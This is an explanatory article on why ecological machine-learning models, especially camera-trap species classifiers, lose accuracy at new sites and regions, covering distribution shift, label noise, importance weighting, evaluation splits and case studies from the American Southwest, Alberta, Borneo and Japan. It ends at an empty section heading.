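# How training data and label quality decide whether ecological machine-learning models work in new places

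## What has to hold for a model to work in a new place

Ecologists use machine learning to identify species in photographs and sound recordings, to classify land from satellite images and to predict where organisms live. Its main attraction is that it can process large amounts of data. Camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion, can produce millions of images in one project, far more than people can comfortably sort by hand. A model trained on the images people have sorted can sort the rest.

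Ecological machine-learning models often perform well on data from the places that supplied their training examples and much worse elsewhere. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, cite a neural network trained on more than three million camera-trap images. Its accuracy was about 97% on images from its training domain and as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. A drop that large can have several causes that call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires some basic probability.

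### The parts of a classifier

To build a model that predicts whether a camera-trap photograph shows a red fox, people first mark several thousand photographs "fox" or "no fox". Each of these answers is a label, written y in formulas. The features, written x, are the quantities that the model receives or computes from each image. In the simplest case they are pixel values; for a model that maps crops from satellite images, they might be the greenness of a field on twenty dates. The labelled photographs form the training set, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to match its outputs to the labels as closely as it can. This is supervised learning, and a supervised model that sorts inputs into classes is a classifier.

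Most classifiers estimate p(y|x), the probability of a label given the features. To minimize errors, the user picks "fox" whenever its estimated probability exceeds one half. The photographs for which this estimate equals one half form the decision boundary.

Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set. The model's score on the test set estimates how well it will do on unlabelled data, but only if the two sets of data are similar. In ecology they often differ, because the place, habitat, season, equipment or species community can change between training and use. Together, these make up the data's setting. Transfer means using a model in a setting that supplied none of its training data, or only a few local examples.

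### Three ways in which a setting can change

Write p(x, y) for the joint probability of features and label, meaning how often each combination occurs in a setting. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

A distribution shift is any change in this joint probability, as *Shift Happens* (2021) also defines it. The factors of the joint probability help identify where the change is.

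Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. For example, the training cameras may have stood in summer meadows and the new ones in snowy woodland. The photographs look different, but a photograph that shows a fox in one place would show a fox in the other. Similarly, a land-cover model trained on flat country may be applied to a region with many steep, shaded slopes, but a pixel with the colours of shaded conifers is conifer forest in both regions. Covariate shift would not affect a perfect model, but a real model approximates p(y|x) well only where it had many training examples. It may also rely on a background that happened to accompany the animal in training and fail when the background changes, as with the cow on a beach in Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), *Recognition in Terra Incognita*.

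Label shift is a change in p(y), the frequencies of the classes, while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. Foxes may appear in half the photographs at one reserve and in one in twenty at another. Wheat may cover 60% of the farmland in one district and 10% in the next, with the same varieties and sowing dates in both. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that p(y|x) can also change under label shift. For example, a blurred reddish animal is more likely to be a fox where foxes are common.

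Concept shift is a change in the relation between features and labels. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) lists two strict forms, one in which p(y|x) changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, and one in which p(x|y) changes while the class frequencies stay the same. A class may look different in a new place. In some regions many red foxes have black or silver coats, so a dark animal there may be a fox, even if dark animals in the training photographs were nearly always dogs. The definition of a class may also differ. One country may define a pixel with 15% tree cover as forest while its neighbour defines the same pixel as shrubland, and a model cannot learn the neighbour's definition from more of the first country's data.

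Real moves usually mix all three kinds of shift, and unlabelled data from the new place may not show which are present. Suppose that photographs from a new reserve contain more reddish blurs than the earlier ones. If foxes are more common there (label shift), the developer should raise every fox probability, but if the autumn bracken is redder (covariate shift), the probabilities should stay as they are. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a study of how to estimate class frequencies in new data, treats the two shifts as impossible to distinguish from the data alone under its assumptions. To tell them apart, someone has to label some of the new photographs or know something about the reserve.

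### What class frequencies do to a score

Label shift is the easiest of the three to work through with numbers, and it shows why the choice of metric matters. Accuracy is the share of all images classified correctly. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of images that contain the species that the model flags. Specificity is the share of images without the species that the model leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct.

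Let the fox model have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At a reserve where 1,000 of 2,000 images hold a fox, it flags 950 of them and also flags 50 of the 1,000 images without one. Precision is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. At a second reserve only 100 of 2,000 images hold a fox. The model flags 95 of those, plus 5% of the 1,900 others, which is another 95. Precision is now 50%, although neither the model nor the look of a fox has changed. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of images that hold the species:

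precision = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

Accuracy is 95% at both reserves, so it doesn't reveal the problem. At the second reserve, a model that always outputs "no fox" would also be 95% accurate. F1 is stricter because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and falls towards zero if either does. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 values for all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

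| | Half the images hold a fox | One in twenty holds a fox | One in twenty, output always "no fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision for foxes | 95% | 50% | undefined |
| Recall for foxes | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| F1 for foxes | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0 |
| F1 for "no fox" | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Macro F1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The useless model gets a low macro F1, but macro F1 also depends on how common each species is. Here it fell from 0.95 to 0.81 only because foxes became rarer. A lower macro F1 in a new region is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model recognises animals less well there.

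*Shift Happens* describes a correction based on Bayes' theorem for cases where the new class frequencies are known. The user multiplies the odds that the model assigns to "fox" by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Here the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:19, so a photograph that scored 95% before now scores 50%, and only photographs that originally scored above 95% should count as foxes. The correction lowers recall somewhat and assumes that foxes look the same in both places. It is not justified under concept shift, because the relation between features and labels has changed in an unknown way.

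### Coverage on the map and coverage in the features

Representativeness is how well the training data cover the conditions and class frequencies under which the model will be used. Most global datasets do badly when judged by a map of sampling sites, which is how people tend to judge representativeness. According to *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, field samples are concentrated in places such as Europe and North America, and within them cluster around intensively studied areas. The article adds that a large gap on the map need not be a large gap in feature space, where each feature is an axis and each site is a point.

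Training data can cover a region geographically without covering its range of feature values, or cover those values without including the region. The sunny and shaded sides of one valley may be a kilometre apart and differ greatly in temperature, soil moisture and vegetation, while coastal California and the Mediterranean have similar climates despite being separated by an ocean and a continent. Nearby places still tend to have similar conditions. *waywiser* (2023), which describes a software package for checking spatial models, explains that a model that extrapolates geographically is therefore more likely to extrapolate in its features as well.

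*Predicting into unknown space?* (2020) introduces a dissimilarity index that measures how well the training data cover a new place in feature space. The user standardises and weights the features, finds the distance from the new place to the nearest training point, and divides it by the average distance among the training data. If the nearest training point is 1.8 units away and the average is 1.2, the index is 1.5. A threshold on the index sets the limit of the model's area of applicability. The threshold comes from cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly withholds part of the training data, trains on the rest and tests on the withheld part. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains that any place more dissimilar than those seen in cross-validation falls outside the area.

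Researchers also use feature space to plan sampling and to judge how novel the test conditions are. *Annual 30-m maps of global grassland class and extent (2000–2022)* used 87 layers of terrain, climate and satellite data to spread 10,000 sample tiles over the range of conditions. *Interaction Effects Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* reports what share of the test area has novel environmental conditions, across data for 1,158 species.

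A low dissimilarity index is only limited evidence that a model will work in a new place. The index measures the distance to the single nearest training point, so one stray sample can make a whole region look covered. It also depends only on the features, p(x), so it cannot detect concept shift, where the same features have different correct labels. For example, California's climate may fall well within the training data of a model built around the Mediterranean, but its native plants are largely different species.

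### Reweighting, and where it stops

If the training data cover the new conditions but in the wrong proportions, statistics offers a remedy. Call the training setting the source and the new setting the target. Importance weighting multiplies the loss, or penalty for error, on each training example by

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Weighting each source example by w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x) gives more influence to examples that are more common in the target than in the source, and less to those that are rarer there. Averaging w(x) times the loss over the source means summing p_source(x) × [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × loss. The source probability cancels, leaving the average loss in the target. This requires p(y|x) to be the same in both settings, so the weighting is a remedy for covariate shift.

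Suppose that 90% of the training photographs were taken by day and 10% at night, while the new site yields half of each. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for day and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for night. A model with 4% error by day and 20% at night has an error of 5.6% on the training mixture. Applying the weights gives 12%, the error to expect at the new site. If the developer trains with these weights, errors on night photographs count more, so training puts more emphasis on reducing them.

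Weighting makes the results less stable. With 1,000 training photographs in these proportions, the weighted set is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted photographs under a standard rule for effective sample size, because the 100 night images carry so much of the weight. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), a few training examples, or even one, can come to dominate the result. The user must also estimate the weights from unlabelled samples of both settings. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in which the true ratio grows without limit as the source data become relatively scarce, so their method caps the estimated weights.

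Reweighting fails altogether where the source has no examples, because p_source(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined and, more importantly, there is no training example to weight. Suppose 40% of the new site's photographs are taken by day, 40% at night and 20% in snow, and the training data contain no snow. The weighted error is 0.4 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.6% however well or badly the model performs in snow, but the true error could be anything from 9.6% to 29.6%. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that if the target extends beyond the source, the weighted loss is lower than the true loss for every classifier.

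In Fang and colleagues' toy example, red and blue points fill four squares in a grid. The training data come only from the left two squares, and each square has one labelled example from the target. Reweighting does well in one arrangement of the colours and fails completely in another. A model can therefore succeed outside its training range if the pattern happens to continue, but there is no way to tell from the training data whether it will. Their own method succeeds in both arrangements because it adds the labelled target examples from the uncovered squares to the training data, which supplies information that reweighting cannot.

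### Wrong labels

The discussion so far has assumed that every label is correct, but volunteers sometimes misidentify animals and field crews sometimes record the wrong crop. The effect on a model depends more on the pattern of these errors than on their number.

Start with two classes and random label noise, meaning errors whose occurrence does not depend on the input. Let q be the true probability that a photograph with features x shows a fox, and let each label flip with probability r. A noisy label reads "fox" in two cases: the animal is a fox and the label did not flip, with probability q(1 − r), or it is not a fox and the label flipped, with probability (1 − q)r. Adding them gives

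noisy probability = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = (1 − 2r)q + r

At q = 1/2, the noisy probability is (1 − 2r)/2 + r = 1/2. If r is below one half, the factor (1 − 2r) is positive, so the noisy probability rises with q and is above one half exactly when q is. The ideal decision boundary therefore does not move. With r = 0.2, a photograph at q = 0.9 drops to 0.74 and one at q = 0.6 drops to 0.56, but both stay on the fox side of the boundary.

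The result goes back to work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988, and later papers have extended it. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the error rate can vary from photograph to photograph, as long as the rate for each photograph is the same for both classes and below one half. Blurred night images with many wrong labels therefore do not by themselves shift the ideal boundary. For K classes, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts the limit at (K − 1)/K, or 90% wrong labels with ten species, if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Volunteers' errors are unlikely to meet that condition, because volunteers mix up species that look alike.

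Systematic label errors, which recur for particular classes, conditions or places, can move the boundary a model learns between classes. Suppose that volunteers label 40% of wolves as coyotes and never label a coyote as a wolf. A photograph with probability q of showing a wolf then has probability 0.6q of being labelled "wolf", which reaches one half only at q = 0.83. A photograph with a 75% chance of showing a wolf has a 45% chance of that label, so even the ideal classifier for these labels will output "coyote". If the volunteers mislabelled 60% of wolves, the chance of a "wolf" label could never exceed 40%, and the model would never output "wolf". More photographs with the same kind of error only make the model fit the wrong boundary more closely. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives the exact condition for the boundary to stay in place.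 It limits the difference between the two classes' error rates, and the limit is tightest where q is close to one half.

BigEarthNet, a large collection of labelled satellite images, takes its land-cover labels from CORINE, a European database that combines national maps. Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, note that countries made those maps by different methods and that the maps are less reliable for sparse vegetation than for rivers and lakes, so the label errors vary by country and class. For errors of this kind, Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that noisy examples are not enough to learn from without clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

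Random noise leaves the boundary in place for an ideal classifier with unlimited data, but it makes the classes harder to tell apart on either side of it. With r = 0.3, a photograph at q = 0.6 ends up at 0.54, so its margin over 0.5 shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04. Detecting the smaller margin takes about six times as many examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, presents a bound on sufficient sample size that grows in the same way, as 1/(1 − 2r)². The factor is 1.6 at 10% noise, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) derives the same factor for a simple majority vote, but cautions that such bounds are loose and that the sample size needed in practice is often modest. This is least likely to be true for a rare species with only forty photographs.

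How well a model copes with wrong labels also depends on the type of model. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes in a ratio of nine to one and flipped 30% of the labels at random. As the data grew, two flexible methods came close to the lowest possible error, 7.0%. Linear discriminant analysis, which derives a straight boundary from the classes' averages and spread, stayed above that error even in large samples.

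Finally, the result holds only for a threshold of one half. Menon and colleagues show that it does not extend to measures such as the F-score, whose best threshold is usually different. Noise that did not harm decisions at the original site can therefore do a lot of harm after a label shift. At the reserve where foxes are rare, the Bayes correction required an original score above 95% to report a fox. A model that has accurately learned from labels with 20% random noise never outputs more than 80%, so if the user applies the correction without allowing for the noise, the model will report no foxes.

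### Random splits and held-out sites

Label errors also distort test scores. If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores only 90%. If the test labels contain the same systematic error as the training labels, such as wolves labeled as coyotes, the score is too high because repeating the error counts as correct. A sound test therefore needs independent labels, called reference labels, which usually come from experts or a field survey.

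The choice of test examples also matters. In a random split, the developer draws some fraction of all the labelled data, say a fifth, for testing. Camera traps often take several frames of one animal a second apart, so near-copies of a test image may well be in the training set, with the same bush in the background. A held-out-site test withholds whole cameras, recorders or regions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) call the corresponding task domain generalization in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift. They distinguish it from subpopulation shift, in which training and test data come from the same sites or regions in different proportions.

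How well a model appears to work can depend on which sites are left out of its training data. *Species‐environment relationships of coastal diatoms from the Sept‐Îles region* reports a model that inferred environmental conditions from algae, with an r² (the share of variation explained) of 0.59. Removing half the samples at random lowered r² to 0.53, while removing the sites within 10 km of each test site lowered it to less than 0.1.

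A random split gives a fair estimate of how a model will perform in an area if the labelled sites are a simple random sample of that area. Researchers dispute whether testing on held-out regions in that case makes a map look worse than it is. When a model will be used somewhere new, the test sites should differ from the training sites in the same way the new sites will. A team that plans to add cameras in the same park should hold out cameras, and one that plans to work in another country should hold out countries. The examples used to choose among versions of a model should be held out in the same way, because the version that scores best at familiar sites may not be the best one for new sites.

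Held-out sites are only a stand-in for the place where the model will be used. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that the only true evaluation for a deployment is a test on data from that deployment. A small test can be useful, but it should not be tiny. If a model classifies 80 of 100 labelled images correctly, the margin of error on its accuracy is about eight percentage points either way, and wider if many of the images come from the same camera. If one image in twenty shows a fox, a random sample of 100 images will include about five with foxes, which is too few to estimate recall for foxes.

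## Camera traps moved to new sites in the same region

The smallest change of location for a camera-trap model is to a new camera in the same region, where the species and vegetation are much the same. Until 2018, researchers seldom measured how much worse models performed after this change. They tested their classifiers at the cameras that had supplied the training images, and none of the classification studies that Beery and colleagues reviewed that year reported a result from a new site.

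### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of the site alone. They picked 20 camera locations at random from the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images. Biologists had labeled the images as empty or sorted them into 15 classes, which were either single species, such as the coyote, or groups, such as birds. The labels contain some errors. In *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, Beery, Morris and Perona (2019) put the annotation error in the wider Caltech collection at up to 5%.

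The team trained models on images from ten of the cameras, kept nine others only for testing, and used the last one to choose among versions of the model. At the ten training cameras, images from even days went into training and images from odd days into a second test set. The team alternated days because splitting the images at a single date put different seasons in the two sets, and the changes in vegetation and species made the test harder for reasons unrelated to the site. Each model therefore has one score for cameras seen in training and another for unseen cameras.

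Keeping the region constant rules out most other explanations for a drop in performance. A coyote looks much the same at any of the 20 cameras, and the class definitions don't change. The two test sets contain similar overall proportions of each class, so label shift is unlikely to explain much of the drop. The remaining differences between cameras are the scenery, angle of view, lighting, camera type and mix of animals passing each one.

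The team took a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and fine-tuned it once on whole images and once on images cropped to the animal. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the class the network rates most probable is wrong.

| Top-1 error, empty images left out | Seen cameras | Unseen cameras | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
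| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 points | 115% |
| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 points | 140% |

Cropping more than halves the error at both seen and unseen cameras. In 1,000 images from a new site, it would reduce the number of wrong labels from about 410 to about 196. However, accuracy still depends on the site. Whole images were 2.2 times as likely to get a wrong label at unseen cameras as at seen ones, and cropped animals were 2.4 times as likely. These crops are a best case, because online workers drew the boxes by hand and an automatic detector would miss some animals.

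Beery and colleagues then estimated how much extra data would make up for the move. For each class, they plotted error against the number of training examples and fitted lines. They measured error as one minus the area under the precision–recall curve, which is different from top-1 error. A class needed about 10,000 examples to reach the same error at unseen cameras as it did with 500 at seen ones. This factor of 20 is only a rough guide, since the fitted lines explain just 26% of the variation on average.

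Detecting animals transferred to new cameras better than identifying their species. The team trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal, and scored them by mean average precision, which summarizes precision across levels of recall. The score was about 77% at seen cameras and 71% at unseen ones, an increase in error of roughly 30%, compared with 115% for classifying whole images. When the team used the most confident detection from each burst of frames, both scores rose to about 85% and the gap nearly closed. A detector only has to separate animals from scenery, not tell a bobcat from a domestic cat. However, at the setting that found 95% of the animals, only 1% of the detectors' boxes were correct.

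### More images and more sites

In a supplement to the Caltech experiment, using four times as many images from the same training cameras raised accuracy at unseen cameras by less than three percentage points. Accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of each training camera's cropped images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them, so most of the gain came from the first doubling. Even that gain is uncertain, because the main experiment also used all the cropped images and reached only 80.4%.

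The number of training sites made just as little difference over the range tested. Beery and colleagues trained on 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 cameras, and performance at unseen cameras was stable from two training cameras upwards. A handful of extra backgrounds was not enough to make the classifier independent of the site. Greater variety among sites could still help, because ten cameras are few and all stood in one region. The team expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten.

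### How a background becomes a shortcut

A camera trap does not move, so all its pictures contain the same rocks, bushes and horizon. Each site also has its own mix of species, so the scenery is a clue to which species is in a picture.

Suppose one training camera faces a large boulder, and 80% of its animal pictures show coyotes and 20% bobcats. Training strengthens the classifier's reliance on any feature that lowers its error, and a boulder in full view is easier to detect than the outline of a small, blurred animal, so the classifier comes to associate the boulder with coyotes.

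Now a blurred animal passes, and its outline is twice as likely to come from a bobcat as from a coyote. The boulder favors a coyote by 4:1 and the outline favors a bobcat by 2:1, so the classifier outputs "coyote" with a probability of two-thirds. That is the best possible answer at this camera, so relying on the boulder doesn't lower the classifier's score in a test at cameras seen in training. But at a new camera with a similar boulder, 80% of the pictures may show bobcats. The same blurred animal then has an eight-in-nine chance of being a bobcat, but the classifier still outputs "coyote" because it learned to associate the boulder with coyotes, which no longer holds at the new camera even though the outline still favors a bobcat by 2:1.

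The Caltech classifier's small input size adds to the problem. At 299 by 299 pixels, a distant animal is only a small patch in a picture that is mostly scenery. Cropping removes background but also enlarges the animal, so the improvement from cropping is consistent with the classifier relying on background but doesn't prove it on its own.

Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, came closer to a direct test by removing the background of the Caltech images in two stages. They first cropped the animals with MegaDetector, an animal detector trained on camera-trap images from many projects. They then used a segmentation model, which traces the outline of an object, to blank out the scenery left inside each crop. These are the averages for the three networks they tested:

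| Input | Accuracy at seen cameras | Accuracy at an unseen camera | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 points |
| Cropped animal | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 points |
| Cropped animal, scenery blanked out | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 points |

When the networks received images cropped to the animal, accuracy rose by about 4 points at cameras seen in training and by about 20 at the unseen one. A larger view of the animal should help at both, so the much greater gain at the unseen camera suggests that the background had caused part of the loss there. Blanking out the rest of the background did not narrow the gap between seen and unseen cameras further. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from lighting, distance and angle of view, and some from the segmentation, which often failed on infrared images and small animals. The unseen images all come from one camera, so the gap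 could be quite different elsewhere.

The same experiment shows that a developer who compares networks only at familiar sites can pick a poor one for a new site. Of the nine networks that Vyskočil and Picek trained on whole images, ResNeXt-50 had the highest accuracy at the seen cameras (86.8%) and the lowest at the unseen one (35.8%). EfficientViT-L3 was second to last at the seen cameras (83.5%) and first at the unseen one (60.4%).

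### The same loss in Alberta and Borneo

Models also lost accuracy at new sites in Alberta, as they did with the Caltech cameras. Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, used 47,279 images from 36 sites in the province's parks, with 55 classes of animals and human activity. Their best single network was 95.6% accurate at sites that had supplied training images. To test new sites, they held out a fifth of the sites in each of five rounds. Accuracy at the held-out sites averaged 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points between rounds.

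Part of this 27-point gap probably comes from near-copies of test images that a random split leaves in the training set. The cameras took bursts of five frames, and the team assigned individual frames at random, 90% to training and 10% to testing. If all five frames of a burst are in the dataset, the chance that none of a test frame's four companions is in the training set is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The Caltech design avoided this by splitting the images by whole days. The score for new sites may also be lower because some species, such as Canada geese, appeared only at particular sites, and holding those sites out could remove those species from training altogether.

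Schneider and colleagues advise ecologists to collect at least 1,000 labelled images per species. In their data, classes with that many images averaged 97% recall, compared with 75% for classes with fewer than 500. These figures come only from sites included in the training data. If the Caltech estimate of a 20-fold difference is roughly right, 1,000 images per species will be much less effective at a new site.

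A new site may also differ in habitat. Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2023), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, tested new cameras with and without a change of habitat in one survey in Malaysian Borneo, where historical logging had left a range of habitats. They graded the camera locations on five levels of disturbance, from untouched forest to open ground, and scored a classifier by mean F1 over 14 classes. The score was 0.76 when training and test images came from the same cameras and the same level, 0.32 at new cameras in the same level, and 0.27 at new cameras in a different level. The first score comes from a slightly different selection of the data, so the comparison is approximate, but most of the drop clearly came with the new cameras, and the new habitat added only a little.

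The Borneo survey also provides better evidence on the variety of training images than the Caltech supplement. Norman and colleagues kept the total number of training images fixed and drew them from one, two, three or four disturbance levels. The score on levels absent from training rose from 0.27 with one level to 0.36 with two and 0.41 with three, then stayed there with four. Since the total was fixed, the gain must come from variety. But images from more levels also came from more cameras, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of habitat from that of the number of sites. The Caltech result may have been flat because variety helps when it widens the range of conditions, and ten cameras in similar country may not widen it much.

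Cropping images with MegaDetector helped more than training on more disturbance levels did. For a classifier trained on a single level, cropping raised the score on the other levels from 0.27 to 0.62, and training on four levels brought the score to 0.73. The images also have to be cropped when the classifier is in use, because a classifier trained on crops did badly on whole images.

A drawback of cropping is that animals the detector misses never reach the classifier. Norman and colleagues first left images with missed animals out of the comparison. Counting them as errors lowered accuracy by 5%. Many showed only a leg or a tail at the edge of the frame, though a person could identify the animal from the rest of the burst. Vyskočil and Picek partly solved this by passing every image without a detection to a second classifier trained on whole images. On Caltech data that included empty images,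 this gave about 68% accuracy, against about 50% when they treated every image without a detection as empty.

Norman and colleagues also warn that changes around a fixed camera can cause errors in long-term monitoring. If loggers clear the surrounding forest, a classifier trained before the clearing may misidentify more animals, and an ecologist could mistake those errors for a change in the wildlife.

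### iWildCam and its early scores

The Caltech experiment had ten training cameras, and its designers expected far more cameras to help. The iWildCam dataset in WILDS, a collection by Koh and colleagues, has 203,029 images from 323 cameras, with 182 classes. The team randomly assigned whole cameras to training, validation or testing, and more than 200 went into training. The cameras come from many parts of the world, but random assignment does not hold out whole regions, so most test cameras probably share a region with training cameras. Random assignment also makes the seen and unseen cameras about equally difficult on average, so a lower score at unseen cameras is mainly due to the move to new sites.

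Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 as the metric because rare and endangered species are often the most important to monitor. On a scale of 0 to 100, a standard network scored 47.0 at cameras used in training and 31.0 at new ones. Training on two hundred cameras was not enough to close the gap, at least for whole images and the networks of the time.

The team also tried three training methods that use the identity of the camera to make a model less dependent on the camera. CORAL, which penalises differences between cameras in the average and spread of the learned features, scored 32.8 at unseen cameras. Group DRO, which concentrates on the training camera with the highest loss, scored 23.9. IRM, which penalises features for which the best classifier differs between cameras, scored 15.1. Only CORAL beat standard training, by less than two points. Such methods may fail here partly because cameras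 record different species. Making features similar across a site full of deer and a site full of monkeys can remove information about the animals as well as the scenery.

These scores date from 2021 and are now out of date. Koh and colleagues chose not to use MegaDetector and treated each frame separately, although they noted that detectors and bursts of frames both improve results. Researchers still use the dataset to test newer models. For example, *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports the accuracy of fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, but accuracy is not comparable with macro F1.

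Current systems lose much less accuracy at new sites. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a pipeline in which MegaDetector finds the animals and a regional classifier, DeepFaune-SSA, identifies them. On datasets that supplied no training images, the pipeline was 90.1% accurate, with a macro F1 of 0.902, and the detector missed the animal in 1.6% of images. Accuracy ranged from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that the classifier does not depend on one habitat's scenery. This evidence is indirect, since some habitats may have species that are easier to tell apart. The classifier had a macro F1 of 0.991 on familiar data, but that test used pre-cropped images, which excluded the detector's mistakes.

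### Region, placement and illumination in Japan

Several things usually change at once when a camera trap moves to a new site. *SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure some of these changes separately, using 12,642 cropped images of animals from farmland and forest in Mie, Shizuoka and Wakayama, Japan. About three-quarters are infrared images taken at night. Experts checked all the labels, and when two of them independently named a species for the same crop, they agreed 95% of the time.

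The team tested a change of region by training on two areas and evaluating on the third, using the five most common species. They tested a change of placement within Wakayama by holding out one camera position at a time. They compared a simple classifier on fixed embeddings from BioCLIP, a model pretrained on images of organisms, with a different network that they fine-tuned in full.

| Accuracy on held-out data | Classifier on fixed embeddings | Fully fine-tuned network |
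|---|---|---|
| Region: Mie | 83.9% | 88.4% |
| Region: Shizuoka | 81.6% | 95.7% |
| Region: Wakayama | 59.3% | 72.5% |
| Placement in Wakayama: three positions in broadleaf forest | 61.4–66.1% | 86.0–92.7% |
| Placement in Wakayama: conifers | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Placement in Wakayama: field | 47.2% | 90.7% |

The regional test was flawed because it mixed photographs from Mie with video from Shizuoka and Wakayama, so the team repeated it with video alone. A fine-tuned network trained only on Shizuoka video reached 72.2% in Wakayama, almost the same as before. Mixing photographs and video therefore does not explain the low score.

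Inoshita and colleagues call the Wakayama gap inherent in the data, because it persisted with four kinds of network and with training methods that included CORAL and Group DRO. But when the training set included images from other Wakayama positions, the fine-tuned network was 78% to 93% accurate at the new positions in the table, so most Wakayama animals are identifiable. The regional test had no training data from Wakayama. However, the Wakayama positions were close together, and three of them were in a single stand of trees, so moving between them was a smaller change than moving between the Caltech cameras.

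Better embeddings also helped. With DINOv2, a model pretrained on general images without labels, the simple classifier reached 80.3% accuracy in Wakayama, up from 59.3% with BioCLIP. Its accuracy in the other two areas rose to about 96%. As with cropping in the Caltech experiment, error in the harder setting fell by about half, but the relative gap between the harder and easier settings grew.

The species mix probably accounts for some of the regional gap. Raccoon dogs dominate in Mie, deer and macaques in Shizuoka, and deer and wild boar in Wakayama. The classifier labelled some of Wakayama's boar, hares and raccoon dogs as deer with 97% to 99% confidence. The change in species mix (label shift) could produce such errors, but so could differences in how the animals look on camera, and the experiment does not separate the two.

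The illumination test used only sika deer, so the species mix could not affect the results. A classifier trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in night-time infrared images, and one trained on the infrared images recognised 75% of the deer in the daytime images. A change in lighting can therefore substantially reduce recognition even when the species stays the same, and a project that trains on daytime images will probably get worse results at night.

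A project without local labels can still have people identify the difficult images. In Wakayama, the simple BioCLIP classifier was 59.3% accurate over all images but 81.5% accurate on the half for which it gave the highest probabilities. Experts would have to identify the other half, and nearly one in five of the automatic labels would still be wrong.

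## Camera-trap models carried to other regions

A camera-trap model used in a new region has to process images with unfamiliar backgrounds, as it would at any new camera, and often unfamiliar species. Developers have tried to prepare models for both by training them on images from many places. An early example is MLWIC2, a free software package for wildlife biologists. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained its models on images from 18 studies in ten US states. Cattle appeared in 51% of the original 6.3 million images, so the team capped each species at 100,000 images per location, which left 2.98 million. They trained one network to sort these images into 58 animal and other classes plus an empty class, and another to detect only whether an image contained an animal.

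Both models scored about 97% on a random tenth of the collection. The team also tested them on datasets from other places.

| Test data | Species model | True class among its five most probable | Empty-or-animal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the collection | 96.8% | – | 97.3% |
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 91.3% | 93.8% | – |
| Caltech, American Southwest | 56.2% | 74.4% | – |
| ENA24, United States | 50.7% | 64.9% | – |
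| Missouri Camera Traps | 36.3% | 65.2% | – |
| Serengeti, Tanzania | – | – | 94.1% |
| Wellington, New Zealand | – | – | 93.9% |
| Karoo, South Africa | – | – | 90.6% |

The species model did well in Saskatchewan and badly on the other three datasets. The Saskatchewan images came from the team's own project, so the cameras may have been set up more like those in the training studies, but differences in species or scenery could also explain the result. Accuracy on outside data rose as the team trained on datasets from more places, going from one dataset to three, then six and so on up to 18. Each added dataset also brought more images, which may explain some of the gain.

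The empty-or-animal model lost only three to seven points, even in countries with largely different wildlife. Like the Caltech detectors, it does not have to tell similar species apart. New species and changes in the mix of species also matter less, because every species counts as an animal. A model that identifies species gets every wildebeest wrong if it has no wildebeest class. The comparison somewhat favors the empty-or-animal model, because a guess between two options is easier to get right.

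### Broadly trained systems and unfamiliar species

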